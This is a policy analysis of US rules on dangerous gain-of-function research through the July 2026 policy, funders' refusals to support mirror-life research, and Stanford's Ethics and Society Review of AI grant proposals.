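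A project fell under the 2012 policy only if it involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and its results included one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or helping it resist treatment. Anyone could easily check the first condition by comparing the organism in a proposal with the list, but the list had obvious gaps. It left out the mousepox virus and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

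The funding pause of October 2014 lasted three years. According to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), NIH lifted it in December 2017 and added a layer of review before the final funding decision.

That review followed a new framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH. The framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens but did not list specific organisms. These are pathogens that could probably spread widely among people and make them seriously ill, and that someone has made more transmissible or virulent. If the funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it referred the proposal to an HHS committee.

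By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. The agency considering a grant, usually NIAID for this kind of work, also decided whether to refer it to the committee. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the framework did not explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One official could take it to mean more likely than not and another barely conceivable.

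Three reviews in about five years could mean that very few researchers proposed such experiments, perhaps because the prospect of review deterred them, or that the agencies kept relevant proposals from the committee. Finding out would require checking a sample of the proposals that nobody referred, because the number of reviews alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The 2024 policy and the suspensions of 2025

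In May 2024 the White House published a single policy covering both dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, effective 6 May 2025. Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers together in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024 to discuss it. The participants supported its goals but doubted that they could apply it. They complained about undefined terms, missing guidance on inspections and risk plans, and a heavy administrative load without funding to cover it. Several expected two universities to interpret the same rule differently. The organisers invited the participants rather than sampling at random, so the workshop is not evidence of how common these complaints were, but people in these jobs would have had to apply the policy. NIH issued guidance in January 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens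 with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. That left institutions only four months to prepare.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Sources differ on the order's legal effect on the policy. Gillum and colleagues write that the order rescinded it, while the University of Maine describes the policy as effective from 6 May 2025 and requires its researchers to comply.

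The order introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and defined it by seven outcomes, without listing organisms. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept applications for such research and told grant holders to look for it in their own projects. In June, NIH issued a notice on terminating or suspending projects. The Department of Agriculture sent out a similar notice and, according to what the University of Maine told its staff, asked about projects with any source of funding, including in-kind support.

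The best available evidence on false alarms under an outcome-based rule comes from 2025, when NIH suspended roughly 40 projects, many of them on tuberculosis. One of the seven outcomes is resistance to a useful treatment, and tuberculosis researchers routinely produce resistant bacteria. They grow the bacterium with a drug and see which mutants survive, to learn how soon the drug will stop working and which other drug to combine it with. Resistant tuberculosis is already widespread in patients, so a resistant strain in a laboratory usually adds little to what is already circulating.

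However, a suspension isn't proof that a project was harmless. A strain that resists the last effective drugs would be a serious matter if it infected a laboratory worker, and some of the suspended projects may have deserved a closer look. Nor can the 40 be turned into a false alarm rate without judging each project. But a policy created in response to fears of a new pandemic stopped work against a disease that people already have, before anyone had set up a review that could clear the harmless projects.

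### Seven outcomes and a second condition

The replacement for the 2024 policy is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. It also replaces the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It prohibits federal funding, at home and abroad, for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

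1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules)
2. disrupting a helpful immune response or making immunisation against the agent less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
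6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

On their own, these outcomes would cover much of microbiology. The definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Virologists often change a human virus's host range by adapting it to mice so that they can test a drug.

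The ban's second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The consequences could also include an information hazard, which is harm from knowledge itself. The definition therefore covers both spillover risk and accident risk, and reviewers do not have to say which one worries them.

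Benefits also enter the definition, somewhat awkwardly. The policy opens by presenting the ban as a response to clear cases in which the benefits do not outweigh the risks. A footnote to the seven outcomes adds that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. If this weighing is part of deciding what counts as dangerous, a sufficiently valuable vaccine experiment could fall outside the ban. Farquhar and colleagues object to gates because a rule based only on harm can't allow for important research, and that objection would then be much weaker. If the weighing comes after the decision, the footnote has no effect on prohibited work.

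### Prohibited and "potential" research

The policy does not ban a further category, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a review. This is research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to the same kind of harm. To meet the policy's definition of "potential", scientists with relevant expertise must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

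There is no matching definition of "substantial risk", the phrase that triggers the ban. Suppose virologists think there is a 5 percent chance that growing a virus in a series of animals will make it more transmissible. Most people would call 5 percent non-trivial, and some would also call it substantial, given what could follow. One official would then send the proposal to review and another would refuse it. A similarly vague phrase in the 2017 framework determined only whether a project got an extra review, but this one can determine whether the project is legal to fund. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the main US society for the field, called the distinction ambiguous as written.

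The purpose of the review is also unclear. Applicants must supply a risk mitigation plan that changes the experiment to ensure no prohibited research takes place. The plan is defined as "not a plan on how to allow" either dangerous or potential dangerous research. Read literally, this excludes the category the review exists to handle. The more sensible reading is that reviewers should help redesign a borderline experiment so that it is no longer borderline, for example by using a weakened strain. This would fit the idea that a score should push researchers toward the safer of two designs, but it would not help an applicant whose question can only be answered with the original design.

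The policy has separate rules for work outside the United States. Agencies may not fund life-science research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern, whatever the topic. The ban on funding research in countries of concern is mostly a research security measure. In other countries, agencies must check that a laboratory doing risky work meets US oversight standards.

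The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves one of these countries, institutions or individuals. A team can develop software for designing new biological agents, or use it to design one, and keep its federal funding. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent or modify an existing one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the administration's AI plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesise pathogens. Under the policy, a group of officials from several agencies will monitor the field.

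The exemption makes sense for accident risk, since a computer file can't infect anybody. It is harder to defend for spillover risk, because a published design for a more transmissible virus can help an attacker even if its designers never built the virus. An untested design is less useful than a tested one, because many would fail, but the difference shrinks as the software improves. The main argument for the exemption is that researchers use the same tools to design vaccines and antibodies, and a ban broad enough to cover the dangerous uses would probably produce far more false alarms than the suspensions of 2025 did.

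### The path of a proposal

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, must decide whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous and confirm the answer in writing. If it may be either, the investigator prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with a review committee at the institution. This committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. A designated official at the institution then certifies the application under penalty of law.

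The funding agency checks the answers in every proposal it is seriously considering and looks for dangerous work that applicants have missed. If research may be dangerous, the agency requests a full assessment and a mitigation plan and sends both to a single national body for independent third-party review. The body should send the agency a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in a public health or agricultural emergency or when the work is critical to national security. The agency then decides. The body's members will come from fields that include microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and it has to publish their names and an annual report on its recommendations.

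The body's independence is open to question, because the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and the Executive Office of the President has the final say on how agencies implement the policy. Still, its power to audit a random sample of up to a quarter of all negative answers each year is an important improvement on the 2017 framework. Nobody could check the unreferred proposals this way before 2023.

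Investigators must keep evaluating their work after it is funded. If it may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. A funding review would probably have approved the mousepox virus project, because nobody expected the result. A duty to stop and report could have delayed publication while someone considered what the result meant for smallpox, although the discovery would already have been made.

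Institutions have to evaluate all their life-science research against the definitions, including work the government doesn't fund. Each year they have to train their researchers and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that have other funding. The U.S. Government text is inconsistent about which institutions need a review committee. In one place the requirement applies to institutions with research that has dangerous potential, and in another to every institution that receives any federal life-science money. A small college that studies plant genetics would need a permanent committee only under the second version.

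An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funds for up to five years. The penalty also applies to someone who fails, even in good faith, to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. New grants will make compliance "material" to payment, which exposes institutions to the False Claims Act, according to the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. Under that act, the government can recover three times its losses from those who knowingly obtain money through false statements. A violation by one researcher may also count as a violation by the university.

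### Waiting for the agencies' guidance

Most of this can't work until the agencies issue guidance. One part of the policy gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* uses the earlier date for agencies and says the university expects to apply the policy fully by 17 January 2027.

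NIH appears to have missed the earlier date. A week after it, the list of rule changes in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still included the policy among future changes and showed no implementing notice from NIH. The list may be incomplete, but it did include NIH guidance of 13 November on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the same executive order covers. The National Science Foundation was further behind. It was still collecting comments on draft grant rules that, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, replace the term "dual use research of concern" with "dangerous gain of function".

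The delay prolongs the suspensions, which stay in force until both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Harvard Medical School reports that the potentially dangerous research NIH had already identified remains paused. The rules allow the government to fund such work after a review, but in late November 2026 it had no working process for approving it, and some projects had been waiting for well over a year.

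### Lists compared with outcomes

The 2026 policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), from a federation of biology societies, likewise contrasts the old, limited list of pathogens with rules about consequences. This contrast slightly overstates the change, since the 2012 policy already used seven effects, but the list no longer limits where they apply.

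Removing the list reduces missed cases. Mousepox was never on it, but a virus that kills vaccinated animals fits the second outcome, and its implications for smallpox would count as an information hazard. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the policy with a similar argument, that no number of lists can cover everything biologists will come up with. Lists also lag behind the research, because officials add an organism only after someone has shown that it is dangerous.

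Rules that reach beyond a fixed list of agents can also halt tuberculosis research. The 2012 policy covered only 15 agents, and neither the tuberculosis bacterium nor the mousepox virus was among them, so the policy would not have applied to the tuberculosis resistance experiments that NIH suspended in 2025.

The size of the trade-off depends on how rare dangerous projects are. Suppose an agency funds 10,000 projects a year and 10 of them are truly dangerous. The figures below are invented but follow the expected pattern.

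| | List and outcomes | Outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Projects flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Dangerous projects flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 44 | 491 |

The broader rule catches three more dangerous projects but requires 450 more reviews, or 150 for each additional project caught. If a review costs $100,000 in staff time and delay, catching each additional project costs $15 million. That is far less than the expected harm avoided under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, but far more under Fouchier's.

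This calculation assumes that every false alarm ends in approval. If a fifth of the additional false alarms lead to cancellation instead, the agency loses about 30 harmless projects for each dangerous one it catches. Some of these would have been tuberculosis studies, so the loss includes lives as well as money. False alarms are tolerable when flagged projects get a quick and reliable review, but very harmful when there is no review, as happened in 2025.

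The audits would be more useful for measuring how reliable applicants' answers are than for catching individual projects. In the example, one of the 9,500 projects with negative answers is dangerous, so auditing a quarter of them would take 2,375 checks and have a one in four chance of finding it. But if auditors found several dangerous projects, the agency would learn that its applicants were misjudging or hiding risks on a large scale. The 2017 framework gave it no way to learn this.

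An outcome-based rule could keep most of its coverage and raise fewer false alarms if the guidance listed experiments that normally do not count. Standard tests of drug resistance in bacteria already common in patients would be an obvious entry. Participants at the Reno workshop asked for practical examples like this. The list could create new gaps if someone stretched an exempt category, but it would start from experiments that biologists have long experience with, whereas anyone listing dangerous organisms has to anticipate unfamiliar ones.

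### Supporters, critics and the chilling effect

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In a Wall Street Journal article that Wain-Hobson quotes, he complained that scientific leaders had promoted these experiments for years as a way to reduce pandemic risk. He compared the policy to the care taken by the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, before starting the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, calculated that it had no chance of blowing up Chicago.

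This case is strong on the burden of proof. Under the earlier rules, an experiment went ahead unless an official raised a concern, and officials referred only three projects. The Fermi comparison is weaker because Fermi had equations for a chain reaction, while the two sides in the flu dispute could not agree even on the rough size of the risk. Nobody can calculate a probability of zero for a new virus, and the policy doesn't require researchers to calculate any probability.

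Wain-Hobson adds that it makes sense to put the responsibility on investigators because they understand their experiments better than any programme officer. He also welcomes the time for reflection that the new steps will force on a field he considers reckless. Investigators' expertise is a good reason to ask them first, but not to rely on their answer, because they also want the grant.

Critics mainly worry that researchers will abandon lawful and useful work because they fear it comes too close to what the policy covers. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Science magazine that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Wain-Hobson replies that NIH has money to spend on such research and no reason to discourage it. That answers the claim about intent, but a rule can have this effect unintentionally.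 An investigator who declares too little could lose five years of funding, whereas declaring too much delays the work by some months for a review. Because the policy's boundary is so vague, many careful scientists will either declare harmless projects, which fills the review body's queue, or choose another topic, which no official record will show.

So far the chilling effect is a prediction. The 2025 suspensions aren't evidence of it, because the government stopped those projects itself. A drop in applications for work on dangerous pathogens, compared with other microbiology, would be good evidence for the critics, especially if it included vaccine and diagnostic research. But supporters want some drop, so the total would mean little without knowing which experiments had disappeared.

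The ASM warns that shutting down research in several of the policy's categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease. Investing in facilities and training is a reasonable response to accident risk, but not to spillover risk.

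Marc Lipsitch's arguments from 2014 only partly support the new rule. The ban covers the flu experiments that he and his co-authors opposed, but their calculation did not include resistant tuberculosis or a crop disease. Someone who accepts their whole argument can still think that the seven outcomes are much too broad.

Both sides also have to account for research done without federal money. A university that takes federal life-science funds must report its privately funded projects, but the policy doesn't ban them, and a company without federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the country would take a new law. Participants in the Reno workshop had already worried that projects would move to less regulated places. If a private funder picks up a dangerous flu experiment, the ban has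 removed little of its risk. A suspended tuberculosis study is less likely to find another backer, because drugs for a disease that mostly affects poor people bring little profit. The losses from false alarms may therefore last longer than the gains from the ban.

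## Mirror life: declining to fund research before it exists

The July 2026 policy also bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, which do not yet exist and may be decades away. A year and a half earlier, a group of scientists had asked funders to refuse this work, and several funders had agreed before the government acted.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA and RNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. In theory, it would live and divide like an ordinary bacterium because its molecules would still fit together, but they would fit poorly with those of other organisms.

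In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other researchers published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Many of them also wrote a longer technical report, according to *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the proceedings of a US workshop. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium in the blood. The viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. It would have trouble finding food because it could not digest many common nutrients. But *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) explains that many bacteria live on substances such as carbon dioxide that have no mirror form, and that others could probably find enough usable food inside a plant or animal.

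These are predictions from known biology. Ireland reports computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work. He finds the evidence on immunity less certain, because some of the sugar structures that immune systems recognise vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, wants laboratories to test this, which they could do without bringing a mirror cell any closer. But confirming whether mirror bacteria would spread through the environment would require creating them, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion article from the National University of Singapore in The Straits Times.

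### From possible harm to a request to funders

*Mirror Life*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, argues against waiting for the first harms before responding, as governments can with most technologies. Once a mirror organism existed, knowledge of how to make it could spread quickly, and containment might then be impossible. Adamala and her co-authors rejected engineered safeguards and concluded that countermeasures could prevent only a fraction of the harm. They recommended that research aimed at mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that "funders make clear that they will not support ..." (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

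They addressed funders because a mirror cell would be expensive. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars for making one. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a RAND scientist adds that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the foundational research by themselves, so legitimate laboratories can stop them by not doing it. Refusing to fund this research therefore reduces both accident risk and spillover risk.

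The warning led to a recommendation without anyone agreeing on a probability. When the possible harm is this large, even a tiny probability of it is enough to outweigh a small benefit. If a mirror bacterium could kill a tenth of 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of that would mean 800 expected deaths. A funder would need either extraordinary confidence that the research was safe or a large benefit to justify the risk.

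### What funders and governments have done

Scientists had raised the danger in *Science* in 1992, but funders do not seem to have given it much weight. According to Ireland, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that planned to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European public funders supported related work. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes how the foundation Open Philanthropy, also in 2019, began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT that included the risks of mirror life. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a later grant for scientists to discuss the threat.

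Adamala herself had been working towards a mirror cell. She writes in the *Firebreak* discussion that she was working on one part of the problem and was not equipped to consider what a mirror cell might do to ecosystems or human health. She changed her mind when others showed her the evidence. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, says that several of her co-authors had also held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Their warning is more credible because they gave up a goal of their own. The authors still have some stake in it, since eleven of them now advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that organises meetings on the subject and asked for the National Academies workshop.

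Funders generally agree, but their responses vary. The US organisation Renaissance Philanthropy announced its refusal in November 2025 under the title "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". Ireland reports that several American funders have taken a similar position or have said that the synthetic biology they pay for should avoid enabling mirror life.

Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has not gone that far. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026, lists work towards mirror organisms as one of many examples of research that someone could misuse. Applicants must show that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and must explore safer methods first where feasible. But declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions", and UKRI will fund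 research that has suitable safeguards and oversight. A proposal for a mirror bacterium ought to fail the benefit test, but a panel would still have to review it and reach that conclusion.

The medical charity Wellcome also asks for risk assessments and safer alternatives without stating what it would refuse to fund. Its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* applies to research on "mirror molecules", followed by "Mirror Life organisms" in brackets, as if they were the same thing. A chemist making a mirror peptide for a drug could conclude that Wellcome sees the work as a step towards a dangerous organism. The UK Government Office for Science (2025) had already published a note from an expert roundtable warning against this confusion, because a ban on everything called mirror life could end useful work on medicines and materials.

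Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. None of these positions is binding worldwide, and The Straits Times points out that many funding restrictions don't apply to private money.

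The funders probably deserve little credit for the change so far. Ireland writes that those who wrote the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so the proposals funders have promised to refuse are mostly ones that no one is submitting. The promises may matter more in ten years, when the work is cheaper and new researchers take an interest in it.

### The same benefits without an organism

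Declining to fund research on mirror organisms is easier to justify if it gives up few benefits. Most of the medical benefits people now expect come from individual mirror molecules rather than whole organisms. Mirror organisms themselves once seemed to offer a good deal. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined a separate industrial biology that ordinary viruses could not infect.

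The body's enzymes break down ordinary peptides (short chains of amino acids) but have trouble with the mirror versions. A mirror drug can therefore last longer, and the immune system is less likely to react to it. The same properties would make a mirror bacterium dangerous. The Straits Times gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids, which doctors give to dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid.

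Chemists can make mirror molecules by joining the building blocks directly. They can also make a mirror enzyme and use it to copy mirror DNA or RNA in a test tube. The product can't multiply if it spills. Speakers at the National Academies workshop saw chemical synthesis and cell-free systems, which run a cell's reactions outside a cell, as possible routes to mirror proteins too.

A funder should therefore credit a mirror bacterium only with the benefits that these methods can't supply. If the bacterium would bring a benefit of 10 and chemical synthesis would bring 9, the funder should credit the bacterium with 1. Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted the same comparison for influenza, between altered viruses and safer ways to prepare for a pandemic.

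The remaining benefit is probably cheap production in bulk. Left-handed glucose tastes sweet but humans can't metabolise it, and someone patented it decades ago as a calorie-free sweetener. It never reached the market because it cost too much to make. A mirror organism that produced it from simple nutrients might bring the price down. Drugs taken in tiny doses have less need of this, because chemical synthesis is affordable in such small quantities. A cheaper sweetener is a small benefit compared with the possible harm.

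### Where to stop

Safer methods do not remove the spillover risk entirely. A laboratory that learns to make larger mirror enzymes for medicine also makes parts that someone could use in a mirror cell. Researchers agree fairly widely that nobody should build the cell, but they disagree on how early to stop research that could lead to it.

The narrowest proposal rules out only research that aims to create mirror life. Fady calls this "a simple ask" and is disappointed that major scientific bodies haven't adopted a moratorium on those terms. Reviewers could apply this rule by reading a project's stated aim, but they would approve work on components of mirror life whenever an applicant wanted them for something else.

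Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but they object that the *Science* article didn't say which earlier technologies should remain open to research. They propose a series of decision points at which researchers would assess the next step before taking it. Two of the five authors are synthetic biologists, so they have an interest in avoiding a broad ban that could restrict their field, but they also have a better idea of what such a ban would stop.

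The most contested step is building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror ribosome could make long mirror proteins far more conveniently than a chemist can. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested this step might be a red line. Researchers could add the mirror ribosome to a mixture of purified components that makes proteins in a test tube. If that mixture became able to reproduce its own parts, they could enclose it in a membrane and might have something close to a cell. Joel Schneider, a chemist at the workshop, thought significant technical hurdles might remain after the ribosome.

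Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but says he could accept their use outside cells if researchers never took the next step. This compromise binds only the laboratory that accepts it, and anyone else who reads the published method could still use it to take that step. The RAND scientist in the *Firebreak* discussion therefore wants research to stop early enough that rule-breakers can't complete the remaining work, even if this sacrifices useful applications.

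Several workshop speakers thought it was too early for such decisions. Romy Chakraborty called choosing measures to reduce the risk premature, Karl Thompson said that significant evidence was missing, and Nicholas Adams thought that natural barriers might prevent a self-replicating mirror organism. These are good reasons to hesitate over banning the ribosome, because a ban would give up real benefits to prevent something that may be impossible. They are much weaker reasons to reject the narrow rule, because a funder that promises not to fund a mirror bacterium gives up almost nothing if nobody can make one.

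Any rule limited to mirror chemistry also misses some of the research that could lead to mirror life. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell made of ordinary, non-mirror components, nicknamed SpudCell, that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. A method for assembling a cell from ordinary parts should in principle also work if every part is reversed. The Straits Times article suggests increasing scrutiny as projects begin to combine the capabilities needed to make mirror life. That sounds sensible, but a funder that sees only its own grants may not notice when two harmless projects, funded by different bodies, would be dangerous in combination.

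Reviewers can at least tell whether a proposal includes a mirror ribosome, whereas they would have to guess at an applicant's ultimate aim or how much closer a project brings a mirror cell. Funders could reasonably decline to fund work on mirror ribosomes for now and pay for better chemical synthesis in the meantime, which would also reduce the benefits lost to the restriction.

### One willing funder

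Even a well-chosen limit on what to fund works only if other funders follow it. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described in 2016. It gets worse with more funders, because the most optimistic estimate in a large group is likely to be too optimistic.

Suppose ten funders each consider a project that would do more harm than good. Each judges it independently and has a 10 percent chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so about 65 percent of the time at least one approves it and the project goes ahead.

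| Situation | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One funder exists | 10% |
| Ten funders, and one approval is enough | 65% |
| Same, but five have ruled the project out in advance | 41% |
| Ten funders, and the project needs two approvals | 26% |
| Ten funders, and the project needs three approvals | 7% |

If half of the funders adopt a firm ban, the risk falls by little more than a third. One funder's refusal prevents the project only when the other nine also refuse, which happens 39 percent of the time. The counterfactual share of a single grant in this example is also 39 percent.

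Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each member of a group give weight to the judgement of the others. A funder that knows nine others have turned a project down should doubt its own favourable view. But a funder may not know that an applicant has been refused elsewhere. Public statements like Renaissance Philanthropy's help because the tenth funder can learn from them what at least some of the others think.

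The high cost of making a mirror cell also offers some protection. The $4 million grant of 2019 was less than 1 percent of the estimated cost of half a billion dollars, so one over-optimistic funder of ordinary size could not pay for the work alone. If the work needs three independent approvals, the chance in the example drops to 7 percent. This protection will weaken as the techniques become cheaper, and funders of medicines and synthetic cells will pay for some of the necessary steps without considering a mirror bacterium.

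A large government could also pay for the whole project. RAND's strategy, as reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, says someone might try because they reject the warnings, trust their ability to control the organism, or want a weapon. It recommends that the United States work with China in particular, since an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The ten-funder calculation does not cover someone who wants a weapon, because that person isn't mistaken about the harm. More careful judgement wouldn't help in that case, but withholding the foundational research might.

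### Why influenza was harder

In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall assess mirror organisms using a set of questions they had earlier developed for gain-of-function experiments. They ask whether the research addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed the benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. They conclude that making mirror organisms fails this test.

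In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson finds this odd because both men have long supported gain-of-function research. He argues that the influenza experiments fail the same questions, since they never delivered the promised ability to predict pandemics and the researchers published no risk-benefit analysis beforehand. The questions have no units or thresholds, so people who value the benefits differently can answer them honestly and still disagree.

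Influenza, however, already causes pandemics, so Fouchier could argue that his experiments helped to prepare for a natural threat. Mirror bacteria could not evolve from existing life, according to the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, so a mirror epidemic could happen only if people made the organism. Nobody can therefore defend making it as preparation for a natural threat.

The influenza researchers also had much more to lose by stopping. They had working laboratories, finished experiments and papers awaiting publication when the dispute began. Only a few groups had considered making a mirror cell, its benefits were distant, and those groups could still work on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. The argument over the mirror ribosome supports this explanation, because agreement breaks down where researchers have current projects and expect to see benefits.

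Funders will therefore probably find it easiest to refuse a line of research before many people have built careers on it. That requires someone to notice the danger early, and Adamala thinks scientists were lucky to catch it in time with mirror life.

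## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: releasing money only after review

Few AI projects have a single obvious danger, as mirror bacteria do, that would let a funder exclude them by name. A typical proposal might be for a tutoring system or a stress sensor, and the harm depends on who uses it later and how. Since 2020, Stanford University has reviewed such proposals individually. Its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) withholds grant money from Stanford researchers until they complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

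US universities have institutional review boards, but these protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, the boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which excludes almost all spillover risk. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* cites this passage as the reason for a separate process. According to the university's *Q&A* with the founders, the philosopher Debra Satz pointed out the gap in an email about a rejected grant. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein, who had been on the same application, developed the idea of tying a wider review to funding.

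### From statement to release

Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, suggests covering three points for each risk: what could go wrong once the research leaves the laboratory, what principle researchers in the field should follow to prevent it, and what the team will do about it. In one example, an employer or an authoritarian government could use a sensing algorithm for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, so the team commits to running the algorithm and keeping the data on those people's devices.

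HAI judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) was the first published evaluation of the process, and a longer preprint, *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), describes the ethics review that follows. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from the applicants' broad field and one with a complementary perspective. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned). The chairs use this rating, which applicants never see, to choose proposals for discussion and to help decide which ones to send back.

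All applicants receive comments. If the panel has few concerns, it recommends the project immediately. Otherwise the applicants have to respond, and their replies and any new commitments become part of the statement. The exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

Applicants can pass the review by changing their project. One team wanted to develop a noninvasive way of sensing stress at work. Its statement acknowledged that employers or repressive governments might misuse the technology, but offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously, so the panel sent it back. The team first replied by explaining how it would protect its own data, which didn't address what a company might do with a commercial version. It then promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from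 the project, and the panel accepted this. An employer could still build a sensor without the protections, so the promise reduces spillover risk only if later developers adopt them.

### What changed in the first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, so any effect the review had was on how researchers planned their work.

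Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58 percent of them said the review had influenced their project's design (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 77 percent). Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67 percent said so. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37 percent of those who had passed the first time would do so only if required.

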